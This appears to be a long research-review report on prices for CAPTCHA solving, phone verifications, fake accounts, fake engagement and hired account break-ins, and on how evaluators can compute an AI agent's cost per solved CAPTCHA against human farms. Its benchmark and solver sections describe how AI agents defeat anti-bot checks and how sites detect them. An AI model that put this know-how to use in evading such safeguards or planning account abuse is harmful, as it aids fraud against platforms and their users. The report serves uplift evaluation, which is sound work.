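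Workers' software now needed to include the website each client was targeting, so anyone who joined a farm could see its customers' targets. Nguyen and colleagues built C-FRAME, a measurement system that posed as workers at two farms through four accounts. It altered each task so that the CAPTCHA provider would return an error. The farm was likely to blame the error on its client and send the next task. C-FRAME could therefore record targets without solving any CAPTCHAs or paying a farm.

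In 92 days between March and August 2023, researchers collected 425,257 requests to solve CAPTCHAs on 1,417 sites. About 60% were aimed at Twitter, mostly to create accounts. Others involved concert tickets, visa appointments and claims for money from legal settlements. A small share was harmless or hard to classify, such as downloads of public records from government websites. The researchers call all the requests attacks, but they couldn't tell how many succeeded. The total also doesn't measure the capacity of the CAPTCHA-solving farms, because it covers only the work that the farms offered to four accounts.

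The requests show which CAPTCHAs an evaluator should price. Google's reCAPTCHA protected about two thirds of the targeted domains, but 84% of the requests were for FunCaptcha, the test that Twitter used. In the price lists that Jin and colleagues collected, FunCaptcha cost $2 to $3.99 per thousand, and the common image version of reCAPTCHA cost 80 cents to $2.99. An evaluator who priced only reCAPTCHA would probably underestimate what a typical attacker paid. An attacker may also need CAPTCHAs solved at a particular time. On one day in July 2023, Nguyen and colleagues saw 419 requests connected with Coldplay tickets as they went on sale. A ticket tout needs a farm to have workers free at that hour, so its average output over the month matters little.

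In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) present Halligan, an agent built on a model that can read images, which solved 60.7% of their 2,600 test challenges. To test it on unfamiliar CAPTCHAs, they opened a worker account at 2Captcha, one of the two CAPTCHA farms in the C-FRAME study. They chose 2Captcha because anyone could join, it was among the most popular services, and it handled many kinds of CAPTCHA. The tasks they received came from nine providers and included 26 types, 17 of which were missing from their test set.

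They also intercepted the data that came with each task. One example lists a rate of 0.001. If that means dollars per answer, the worker earned $1 per thousand answers, the same rate Jin and colleagues found 2Captcha paying for image CAPTCHAs in 2023. The data also included scores for the worker's reputation and accuracy, so the farm was tracking quality.

The experiment confirms that workers at a CAPTCHA-solving farm can hand their tasks to an AI. Jin and colleagues report that 2Captcha was advertising its answers as entirely human in 2023, but Teoh's team was able to connect a program to an ordinary worker account.

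### Prices up to 2026

The most recent price survey by researchers, *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, July 2026), gives prices of 10 cents to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs across seven services. *ThermoCAPTCHA*, also from 2026, gives $1 to $4, but that range comes from earlier sources, so it isn't independent evidence that prices have stayed the same.

| Date | Workers' pay per thousand | Customers' price per thousand | Source |
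|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Up to $10 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2009 | $1 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | Commonly $0.50–$0.75 | Commonly $2, as low as $1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012, Antigate only | $0.35–$1 | $0.70–$1 | Krebs on Security |
| 2023, text | $0.26 at one service | $0.40–$1.39 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2023, other types | $1 for images at one service | $0.60–$3.99 | Jin and colleagues |
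| 2026, all types | – | $0.10–$5 | Ousat and colleagues |

Solvers' pay fell by more than 90% between 2007 and 2010. Customer prices have not dropped comparably since then, though the later figures cover different services and harder tests. Antigate has the most nearly continuous price series because it still operates, now as Anti-Captcha. It advertised $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2010 and charged 70 cents to $1 in 2012. In 2023 it charged 70 cents for text CAPTCHAs and up to $3 for FunCaptcha, and in 2026 it charged $2 to $5. Much of that increase may come from a change in the types of CAPTCHA customers submit.

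### Reading a price list

The 2026 price range is too wide to serve as a baseline. An agent that costs $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs would cost ten times as much as the cheapest offer and a fifth as much as the most expensive. Part of the spread comes from software. Ousat and colleagues describe the services as mixtures of human and automated solving, and the proportions can differ between services.

In 2023, Jin and colleagues found a difference in price between human and AI services. Four of their five services advertised human workers and charged $1.79 to $2.99 per thousand for hCaptcha, another common image test. The fifth advertised that it used only AI and charged 60 cents. It answered most kinds of CAPTCHA faster and more consistently than the others, and succeeded more than 80% of the time on most of them. The researchers took its speed and price as proof that no people were involved,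 which is plausible, but speed alone can't rule out a few workers handling the difficult cases. An evaluator should still classify the 60-cent service as existing AI and not use its price as the price of human labor.

A listed price doesn't guarantee that the service works. Three of the five services in the 2023 test listed FunCaptcha at $2 to $3.99 per thousand. Every time Jin and colleagues sent them one from Microsoft's Outlook registration page, the services replied that it couldn't be solved. An evaluator who relied on the price lists would have entered a few dollars per thousand, even though the cost per success had no finite value because no attempt succeeded.

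A higher price also doesn't necessarily buy better work. In 2010 some services charged $6 or more because popular spamming programs sent them customers, often in return for a share of the revenue. One service that charged $6 returned the same error messages as DeCaptcher and took almost exactly as long to answer. Motoyama and colleagues suspected that it was passing the work to DeCaptcher, which charged $2. For a customer who could switch, the relevant baseline was $2, or up to $5 at a busy hour.

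## Pricing fake accounts, engagement and hired attackers

Solving a CAPTCHA often isn't enough to open an account, because most large platforms also text a code that the visitor must enter. Attackers can also buy these codes from vendors who keep thousands of SIM cards to receive them. Public price data for these phone verifications now cover nearly every country. For other abusive work, such as posting fake comments or breaking into an email account, the best evidence comes from researchers who posed as customers and checked what they received.

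### A daily price for a phone verification

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, including social networks, shops, dating apps and cryptocurrency exchanges.

The researchers found seventeen vendors and chose from the ten with the most web traffic. They wanted vendors whose published prices and stock a program could read, and whose verifications seemed as good as other vendors'. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* notes problems with several of the ten, including prices hidden behind a login, suspected reselling and suspected virtual numbers, which have no SIM card. It counts five vendors in the price index, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed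 across hundreds of online platforms*, which announced the study, counts four at any one time. With so few vendors, a change at one could noticeably shift the average for a country.

The index weights each price by the vendor's stock. If one vendor lists a million verifications at 5 cents and another lists 10,000 at 50 cents, the average is about 5.4 cents. This average reflects what is on offer, which may differ a lot from what customers pay. If the 5-cent verifications seldom work, for example, experienced customers may buy the 50-cent ones.

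From July 2024 to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. Prices also differ by platform, with worldwide averages of 8 cents for Shopify and Grindr, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. An evaluator therefore needs the price for the attacker's platform and country.

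Much of this price covers SIM cards and equipment rather than labour. An AI agent can fill in a registration form, but it still needs a phone number that can receive the code. A US verification costs 26 cents and solving a thousand CAPTCHAs costs $2, so an agent that solved the CAPTCHAs for free would reduce the combined cost by less than 1%.

### Prices before elections

The researchers also compared prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to Telegram and WhatsApp users being able to see phone numbers. A campaign aimed at one country's voters needs local numbers on those apps, but a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election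 without most readers noticing where it was registered.

This pattern fits higher demand from political campaigns, but the index doesn't identify buyers. Prices can also rise when supply shrinks, such as when a platform tightens its checks before a vote. If demand was the cause, vendors couldn't find enough extra local numbers within a month to stop prices from rising.

At WhatsApp's average price, the 15% increase adds only $153 to the cost of a thousand accounts, which would hardly stop a well-funded campaign. Saving $153 by using an AI agent would also be unlikely to change the campaign's plans.

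### What a verification costs when some fail

The Cambridge team bought verifications to see whether they worked. For US Facebook accounts, 21% of those from one large provider worked, compared with more than 90% from another. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms have learned to block them. Platforms find it much harder to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

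Suppose the unreliable provider charges 10 cents, the reliable one charges 30 cents, and neither gives refunds. A working verification then costs 48 cents from the unreliable provider and 33 cents from the reliable one. Failures can add further costs because, as Dek notes, some platforms ban the IP address after a failed registration. If replacing the address costs 5 cents, the totals rise to 66 and 34 cents. An evaluator who used the lowest list price would set the baseline at 10 cents, less than a third of what the attacker would have to spend.

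List prices can also be for something no longer sold. Vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned third parties from registering accounts. The 8-cent Russian average was therefore out of date before the study appeared that December.

### Accounts bought ready-made

Attackers can buy fake accounts instead of registering them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They usually ordered a thousand at a time, every two weeks where they could. Accounts cost 1 to 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents, and individual merchants seldom changed their prices. The merchants fulfilled 140 of 144 orders, 70% of them within a day.

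Eight merchants tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the researchers the same thousand accounts three times. The researchers left the passwords unchanged so that Twitter could watch for other people logging in. Someone else logged in to 10% of the accounts, and merchants resold 6% to another customer, typically within five days. Four merchants resold nearly everything the researchers had bought from them.

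The type of seller also affected how long accounts lasted. Among the unused accounts, Twitter eventually suspended 57% of those from sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, but only 5% of those from merchants with their own websites. Several Fiverr sellers charged 7 cents per account. At those suspension rates, a lasting account costs about 16 cents from these sellers and just over 4 cents from a website that charges 4 cents per account.

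The researchers then helped Twitter disable 95% of the fraudulent accounts they had traced to the 27 merchants. Merchants typically kept accounts for a month before selling them, so this disabled unsold stock as well. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived suspended, but prices did not rise appreciably. At 4 cents per account, the cost of a working one rose to 40 cents, unless the merchant replaced the suspended accounts, as some promised to do within 48 hours.

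Suppose an evaluator had tested an agent at that point and found that it produced working accounts for 20 cents each. The agent would have shown no uplift over the merchants' list prices, even though it would have halved what an attacker paid per working account. A baseline that leaves out failures understates the cost of human services, and therefore the agent's uplift. The evaluator would also have to test the agent after the crackdown, which might block the agent's accounts too.

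Thomas and colleagues had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, but they also collected advertised prices for other platforms. Facebook accounts were advertised at about 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The gap suggests that phone verification raised attackers' costs, though the researchers warned that some of these untested offers might be scams. Their evidence about email checks was firmer. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one.

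### Prices on a freelance marketplace

Attackers can post jobs on freelance sites and invite bids, so these sites should provide good evidence about prices. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues examined 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. They judged 29% of a random sample of 2,000 to be abusive. The abusive jobs ranged from opening accounts in bulk to writing filler text to raise a website's search ranking.

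The public bids were nearly useless as a guide to prices. The researchers posted 15 jobs and received 228 bids, of which only 47 matched market rates. Most of the others were minimum bids, used as placeholders while the bidder negotiated in private. To track trends over time, the researchers used the prices that buyers offered in their advertisements. They could extract a price from only about a tenth of the advertisements, and the final price might have differed from the offer. The site recorded a chosen worker for fewer than half of all jobs.

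The researchers also tested delivery by hiring nine freelancers to supply between 3,500 and 7,000 email accounts each. Eight delivered something, and for seven of them at least 76% of the accounts worked. The other freelancer filled an order for 5,000 by repeating the same 508 accounts, of which only 16%, or about 80, worked. At a hypothetical cent per account, that order would have cost $50, or about 63 cents per working account. A high rating did not guarantee an honest seller, since previous customers had given this freelancer an average of 9.6 out of 10, though none of the other seven had a lower rating.

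Even a working email account may not suit the buyer. *Understanding the Role of Outsourced Labor in Web Service Abuse* (Motoyama, 2011) describes a freelancer who used email addresses to open Facebook and Craigslist accounts before selling them. About 77% of the addresses still worked, but they would have been of little use to someone who wanted to open new Facebook accounts.

The price also depends on where the attacker buys. One supplier charged $20 per hundred webmail accounts on its own website, but hired freelancers to create accounts at other webmail services for $10 to $20 per thousand. A large operation could presumably buy at close to the lower price, so the website's price would overstate how much an agent could save it. Software probably also did much of the work, since the 500 accounts the researchers bought from this supplier were created only 2.8 seconds apart on average.

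### Likes, comments and followers

Fake engagement is cheap, but comments cost much more than views. For about €10, a buyer could get 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to 2022–2023 figures that the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index quotes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. That is about €0.11 per thousand views, €1 per thousand likes and €50 per thousand comments. Of the three, only comments have to be written, so a language model could replace the most labour there. But the €50 also pays for the accounts that post the comments, and an attacker using a model would still need those accounts.

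In an earlier test, NATO StratCom COE spent €300 with 16 sellers and received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. Four weeks later, four fifths of these were still online. A buyer who needs engagement to last a month should therefore budget about 25% more. The loss may differ between platforms and years. NATO StratCom COE's 2024 report credited X with removing half of the fake accounts it had identified.

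Motoyama and colleagues hired ten freelancers to each find a thousand followers from the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom for pages about cosmetics. Nine reached a thousand, but only one seemed to have supplied real users. Another supplied accounts entirely from Bangladesh, and half of the accounts in one freelancer's batch also appeared in another's. Bids for this kind of work were typically 2 to 3 cents per follower or friend, and the accounts supplied were usually fake.

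An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with an agent by counting followers without checking who they are. The evaluator may also need to check how quickly the followers were added. One freelancer added more than 500 a day, which Motoyama considers a strong sign that the page's owner had paid for them. Faster delivery is usually an advantage, but here it could help the platform catch the buyer.

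### Hiring someone to break into an email account

Customers pay hundreds of dollars for access to a particular person's email. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues approached 27 services that advertised this work. With Google's cooperation, they set up 34 fictitious victims, each with a Gmail account, a website and an invented associate, such as a spouse or colleague. The accounts required a code sent by text message as well as a password.

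Ten services never replied. Nine refused the job, some saying they no longer attacked Gmail although they still advertised it. Three were scams. One of these showed a fake progress bar and then asked for money to unlock the password it had supposedly found. Only five services attempted a break-in. They attacked several of the fictitious victims' accounts, and Mirian and colleagues counted five of the jobs as successful.

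| Successful job | Advertised price | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Service A, first job | $230 | $307 |
| Service A, third job | $460 | $460 |
| Service B | $383 | $383 |
| Service C | $92 | $100 |
| Service E | $123 | $383 |

Service C delivered only a password, which was not enough to open the account. It asked for more money to get past the text-message code, took the payment and stopped replying. The lowest price that bought real access was therefore $307. The cheapest advertisement offered a break-in for $23 to $46, but that service never answered. An evaluator who used $23 as the human baseline would have understated the price of access by a factor of 13.

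The five services that made an attempt charged nothing for failed jobs, so the price paid is already a cost per success. However, a newcomer has to find a working service first, and only three of the 27 could log in to the accounts. The newcomer may also lose deposits to scams while searching. An agent priced at $350 might save nothing for someone who already knows service A, but save a newcomer weeks of searching.

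These successes depended partly on the researchers, who sometimes posed as victims, clicking the links and entering the codes. Real people would not always do so. Google found that the three working services supplied a valid text-message code for only 34% of their real targets' accounts. A fair comparison would test an agent on victims who behave as the services' victims did.

The three services were also small. Google traced 372 targets to them over seven months in 2018, about 13 a week. This is a minimum, because Google could not see people who received a fraudulent message but never entered a password. It is unclear whether the services lacked staff or customers willing to pay $300 or more. If they lacked staff, an agent could increase the number of attacks even at the same price, but if they lacked customers, it would have to be cheaper. An agent that solves CAPTCHAs could add much less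 abuse in either case, because human solving is already plentiful and costs almost nothing.

The Gmail prices are old and were changing quickly. Service A's advertised price rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. Mirian and colleagues suggest that stronger protection by Google may be one reason. Google added further defences after the study, so the 2018 figure can't be used as a current price.

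### Phone farms in 2026

More recent evidence often comes from companies that sell fraud protection. One of them, HUMAN Security, bought and took apart a phone farm kit in July 2026. A phone farm is a bank of phones that one person controls with software. The company estimated that a scam operation could run on $2,790 a month (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). Some operators rent phones in the cloud instead of owning hardware.

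To compare this operating cost with the price of an account, we need to know how many accounts the farm produces. At $2,790 a month, each working account would cost $2.79 if the farm opened 1,000 a month, or 14 cents if it opened 20,000. The same money would buy about 10,700 US verifications at the Cambridge average of 26 cents, before allowing for failures.

The kit is also a poor guide to the price of human labour, because AI already writes the automation scripts and talks to the victims. HUMAN Security says one bot can hold hundreds of romance-scam conversations at once, replacing work that once required compounds full of coerced workers. The company has an interest in making the threat sound serious, and its $2,790 figure is a cost estimate, not a measurement of successful scams. In a comparison with a new agent, such a farm belongs among the existing AI tools.

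### A checklist for underground prices

Before entering a price in the baseline, an evaluator should be able to answer five questions.

- **Was the price asked or paid?** An advertisement may be an opening bid, a lure or a retail price that large customers avoid. If nobody has recorded a completed purchase, the evaluator should label the figure as an asking price.
- **Did anyone test delivery?** The test has to match the attacker's purpose, such as an account that still works after a week. The evaluator also needs to know whether the seller charges for failures.
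- **Is the seller a scam?** High ratings and a professional website prove little. A small trial order gives better evidence, though a seller may treat a large order differently.
- **Is the stock real?** Several sellers may be offering the same accounts, and a platform may already have suspended them. Adding up the advertised stock can therefore greatly exaggerate how much an attacker could buy.
- **How old is the price?** The evaluator should record the date of the purchase, not just of the publication, and check whether the law or the platform's defences have changed since.

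The answers will often give a range instead of a single figure. If both providers in the Cambridge test had charged the US average of 26 cents without refunds, a working Facebook verification would have cost about 29 cents from the reliable provider and $1.24 from the unreliable one. Both figures are based on asking prices that were more than a year old by December 2026. An agent that delivered the same result for 50 cents, including the phone number, would save nothing for a customer of the reliable provider and 74 cents for a customer of the unreliable one. The evaluator would need to make a new test purchase before deciding which customer the attacker resembles.

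## Measuring what an agent pays per solved CAPTCHA

Solving farms publish a price per thousand CAPTCHAs. Agents have no published price, so an evaluator has to calculate one from what the agent spends and how often it succeeds. Comparing an agent with a farm takes three measurements: the share of whole challenges the agent passes, the seconds it needs per pass, and the dollars it spends per thousand passes, including the cost of failed attempts.

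Failed attempts add to both the cost and the time per solved CAPTCHA. If each attempt costs 1 cent and takes 20 seconds, an agent that passes half the time costs $20 per thousand passes and takes an average of 40 seconds per pass. Attempts that miss the website's time limit count as failures, as they do for a farm.

### A right image, a right answer and an accepted session

In one common CAPTCHA, the visitor sees nine small pictures and must pick all those that show an object such as a bus. Researchers report success on such tests in three ways. Per-image accuracy is the share of single pictures labeled correctly. A correct answer requires the right choices across the whole grid. An accepted session ends with the website letting the visitor through, which may take several grids, and the website may reject a visitor who answered correctly but behaved oddly. For most tests, CAPTCHA farms now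 sell the token that proves acceptance, so only accepted sessions are comparable with their prices.

In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) tested their own solver. It labelled 85.4% of stored pictures correctly. On Google's live reCAPTCHA demo page, it solved 87.9% of puzzles at the first attempt and passed all 100 sessions.

None of these figures can be calculated from the others. If a solver had to label nine pictures correctly and its errors were independent, 85.4% accuracy per picture would give only 24% per puzzle. The live puzzles were much less strict. The stored pictures often contained several objects, and the solver had to name the main one from 16 possibilities. In a live puzzle about buses, mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle does no harm.

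The 100 sessions took 206 puzzles, including 25 that the solver failed and replaced. An accepted session therefore cost about twice as much as a single puzzle. The median time was 35.2 seconds per session and 17.1 seconds per puzzle. Comparing the cost of one puzzle with a farm's price would understate the solver's cost by about half.

### Eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA

A correct answer can also fail because of how the agent reached it. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 by giving eight AI models ten families of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. The tasks ranged from typing distorted letters to sliding a puzzle piece into place.

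They first showed each test on a clean page, then surrounded it with ordinary web content and decoy buttons. For eight of the families, they also recorded the agent's clicks and drags and rejected any correct answer that this action trace did not support. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model | Clean page, ten families | Cluttered page, ten families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and action trace, eight families |
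|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Clutter lowered the scores of four of the five strongest models by 8 to 11 points and did not affect GPT-5.4. The trace check lowered scores far more. If an attempt costs the same with or without the check, the check multiplies the cost per success by 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two models also cost the same per attempt, Opus would be cheaper per solved CAPTCHA on a site that checks only the answer, and Gemini would be cheaper on a site that also checks the trace.

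Solve rates vary widely between CAPTCHA families, which is not visible in the averages. Four models typed distorted letters perfectly, but when the task was to click icons in a given order, the best model succeeded 55.5% of the time and the average was 21%. An attacker has to solve whichever family the target website uses, so the evaluator needs the solve rate for that family.

Song and colleagues don't report what the attempts cost or how long they took. They allowed up to 20 minutes per challenge, so some successes might have come too late for a real website. Their trace checks are also simpler than the detection systems of real sites, which can draw on many other signals. HLL is good evidence about which tests are hard for agents, but without cost data we can't use it to calculate a price per solved CAPTCHA.

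Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, but CAPTCHA research has not kept up. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (September 2026) evaluated GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on a new motion-based test. The best result in *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Published success rates probably understate what the newest models can do on the same tests.

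Earlier results went out of date quickly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) found that the best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40% of its puzzles, while people solved 93.3%. Running the agent once through the 20 puzzle types cost $66.40, or about $8,300 per thousand puzzles solved. The agent failed at "Bingo", a puzzle in which the visitor swaps two symbols to complete a line. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later found that leading models solved it 80% to 90% of the time.

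Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types of puzzle, on which people succeeded 98.8% of the time and the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded 5.9% of the time. They had kept only types that Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed in a pilot, so low scores were to be expected, but the result does show that a website can still find tests that people pass and agents usually fail. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run, or at least $100 per success. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded only 3.2% of the time but cost $6.50 in total, or roughly 40 cents per success, so an attacker who could retry freely would choose it over GPT-5.2.

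### From tokens to dollars

Developers charge for a model by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Pictures count as tokens too. *COGNITION* calculates the cost of an attempt from the published prices:

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per success. GPT-5, the strongest model in that study, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If an attempt used 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a thousand attempts would cost $6.88. At a 90% success rate, a thousand successes would cost $7.64.

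At these prices, a farm that charges $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs is hard to match. Two dollars buys 200,000 output tokens, or 200 per CAPTCHA, assuming that image input is free and the model never fails. Models that reason at length use far more. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 18,500 reasoning tokens at its highest setting on the puzzles of Liu and colleagues. *COGNITION* leaves out reasoning tokens that the developer doesn't disclose, so it understates costs when the developer bills for them.

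If a website allows *k* attempts per session and each succeeds with probability *p*, the agent makes (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / *p* attempts per session on average. *COGNITION* multiplies this number by the cost of an attempt to estimate the cost per success. But the product is the average cost per session, including sessions that fail.

Take an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, pays 1 cent per attempt and may try up to three times per session. It makes 2.71 attempts per session on average and spends 2.71 cents, but only 27.1% of its sessions succeed. A success therefore costs 10 cents, the same as without the limit. The limit still matters if, for example, the website blocks the visitor after the third failure.

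The study ran seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. A success with GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents on the easier types and ten to a hundred times as much on six hard ones, such as adding up dice or placing a dot at the end of a path. Per thousand solved, the unit the farm uses, the easier types cost less than $100. If the easier types cost close to $100, the hard ones cost $1,000 to $10,000.

The farms usually charge $1 to $4 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs. To match even the top of that range, the agent would have to cost no more than 0.4 cents per success, which is 1/25 of the 10-cent limit. Because that limit is only an upper bound, the agent might come close on some of the easiest CAPTCHA types.

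*COGNITION* nevertheless concludes that models solve the easier types at "human-like cost". It assumes a human price of 0.5 to 2 cents per CAPTCHA, or $5 to $20 per thousand, which is well above what farms usually charge. An agent at $8 per thousand falls within that range but costs at least twice as much as an ordinary farm.

### The agents beside the farms

Among the general-purpose solvers with a published cost, the Halligan agent comes closest to the farms' price. It solved 60.7% of its test challenges, and Salman and Bicakci report that it took a median of 21.8 seconds per challenge. They give its cost as $2.40 per 100 "solutions" in one place and per 100 "puzzles" in another. A thousand successes therefore cost $24 if the figure covers only solved challenges, or $39.54 if it covers all attempts. Halligan was at least six times as expensive as a farm charging $4 per thousand, and possibly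 40 times as expensive as one charging $1.

The same comparison includes Oedipus, a solver that breaks a puzzle into small steps for a language model. It solved 63.5% of puzzles, took more than 100 seconds on each and cost $3 to $13 per 100. In *Robot Visions* (2026), a general model solved one kind of reCAPTCHA puzzle 95.5% of the time for 8 to 55 cents per attempt, and another kind 50.5% of the time for 12 to 66 cents.

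| Solver | Success rate | Seconds per attempt | Dollars per thousand successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms of human workers | 80–89% on typed letters | 20–40 on images | 1–4 |
| GPT-5 on the easier types, *COGNITION* | Mostly above 40% | Tens | Under 100 |
| GPT-5 on the six hard types, *COGNITION* | 0–30% | Tens | 10 to 100 times the easier types |
| Halligan | 60.7% | 21.8 | 24–40 |
| Oedipus | 63.5% | Over 100 | 30–205 |
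| General model on one kind of reCAPTCHA, *Robot Visions* | 95.5% | 38 | 83–579 |
| General model on another kind, *Robot Visions* | 50.5% | 84 | 228–1,301 |

The solvers faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does suggest that an attacker who could use a farm had little financial reason to pay for any of these agents.

The Halligan figure may be out of date, because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If the agent's cost had fallen as fast as Erol and colleagues found for mathematics problems, $24 would have become $4 within about 7 to 18 months. But the much higher figures in *Robot Visions* date from September 2026, so newer models don't automatically make solving cheaper. A model that reasons for longer may cost more per attempt than the one it replaces.

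The software around the model also affects the price. *CaptchaAgent* used the same models as an ordinary browser agent and spent slightly less on them, but solved 21 to 26 percentage points more of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 46.8% of them, at roughly half the ordinary agent's model cost per success. That comparison leaves out the cost of the extra computing for its other parts. An evaluator who tests a model only in a basic agent may therefore overestimate what a skilled attacker would pay.

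The agents are also slow. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) tested models on a CAPTCHA that asks the visitor to click inside the one circle with a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all ten examples right but took 88 seconds on average, or 44 with less reasoning. A conventional image-processing program also got all ten right, in 1.4 seconds each. Ordinary software is therefore the relevant baseline for this CAPTCHA, and the agent gives an attacker no advantage over it.

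If an agent is fast enough, throughput depends on how many copies the attacker can run. Halligan takes 21.8 seconds per attempt, which comes to about 36 seconds per success, or 100 successes an hour. A farm with 500 workers who take 30 seconds per answer supplies about 60,000 answers an hour, and an attacker would need 600 copies of Halligan to match it.

### A general model that trains a small one

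All these general models cost more than a farm because the attacker pays for a large model on every puzzle. Salman and Bicakci's solver uses a small image classifier when its confidence is high and a larger general model otherwise. The larger model's answers then become training examples for the classifier, so the solver needs the expensive model less often as it processes more puzzles. A farm still has to pay a worker for every puzzle, however many it has already solved.

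The small model takes 4 milliseconds per picture and the larger one takes 225. In the live sessions, the larger model handled 37% of the pictures. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about as many as two puzzles supply, the small model recognised 96% of new ones. Boats look less alike, and after training on only six pictures of them, it recognised fewer than half. Training on five pictures of taxis also lowered its accuracy on the objects it already knew by about 7 points.

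Small models cost very little to run. *Robot Visions* estimates that its two models need 10 to 15 joules per challenge on an ordinary computer. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand attempts costs less than a tenth of a cent. Even with the models right only 58% and 43.5% of the time, electricity would cost less than a fifth of a cent per thousand correct answers.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Salman and Bicakci list the cost of their own solver only as "On-premises", meaning it runs on the owner's hardware with no charge per use. They don't price the computer, building and repairing the solver, retraining it, or the internet connections that a large operation would need.

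A rough calculation suggests that computer rental alone could determine whether the solver is cheaper than a farm. At 35.2 seconds per session, one copy of the solver completes about 100 sessions an hour. If a suitable machine rents for a hypothetical 50 cents an hour, a thousand sessions cost $4.90, slightly more than a farm charges. But the models need less than a second for a nine-picture puzzle, so the machine spends most of its time waiting. If ten sessions could share it, the cost would fall to 49 cents per thousand, less than the farms charge. An evaluator would therefore have to measure how many sessions one machine can handle at once.

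A similar reversal has already happened for hCaptcha, where the AI-only service of 2023 charged less than the services with human workers. An attacker can buy from such a service without building anything. As more farms adopt the same models, the baseline price may fall along with the agent's cost, so owning a solver could still give an attacker little uplift.

A solver that retrains itself also weakens the old defence of changing the test before solving software has paid for itself. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which the website altered its pictures every month to make the small model misclassify them. In some months its accuracy on the altered pictures fell almost to zero, but after retraining it averaged 60% to 64%. The simulation covered only altered pictures of familiar objects. If a general model fails a new kind of test, as nearly all did on the 27 types Liu and colleagues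 designed, it provides few correct answers for retraining the small model.

### Whether the website notices

A website that recognises an agent can block it even if the agent solves every puzzle. The 100 accepted sessions came from one ordinary home connection on a demonstration page, which is very different from opening a hundred thousand accounts on a site that watches for abuse. An earlier reCAPTCHA solver, by Plesner and colleagues, also passed every session in its full set-up, but according to Salman and Bicakci, a version without one of its disguises could get no further after 20 runs.

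Replacing blocked connections adds to the cost per success. If a new connection costs a hypothetical 5 cents and lasts for 20 sessions, it adds $2.50 per thousand sessions, about as much as a farm charges to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs. If it lasts for 1,000 sessions, it adds only 5 cents. A farm's customer also needs connections for the program that visits the website, so the evaluator should count only the cost of the additional connections the agent needs.

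Short tests can easily miss blocks that begin only after many runs. Proof of Human, an October 2026 test of whether websites detect AI agents, used 20 runs for each combination it tried, so it would have missed a block that began on the twenty-first. The company that ran the test sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' detection fails.

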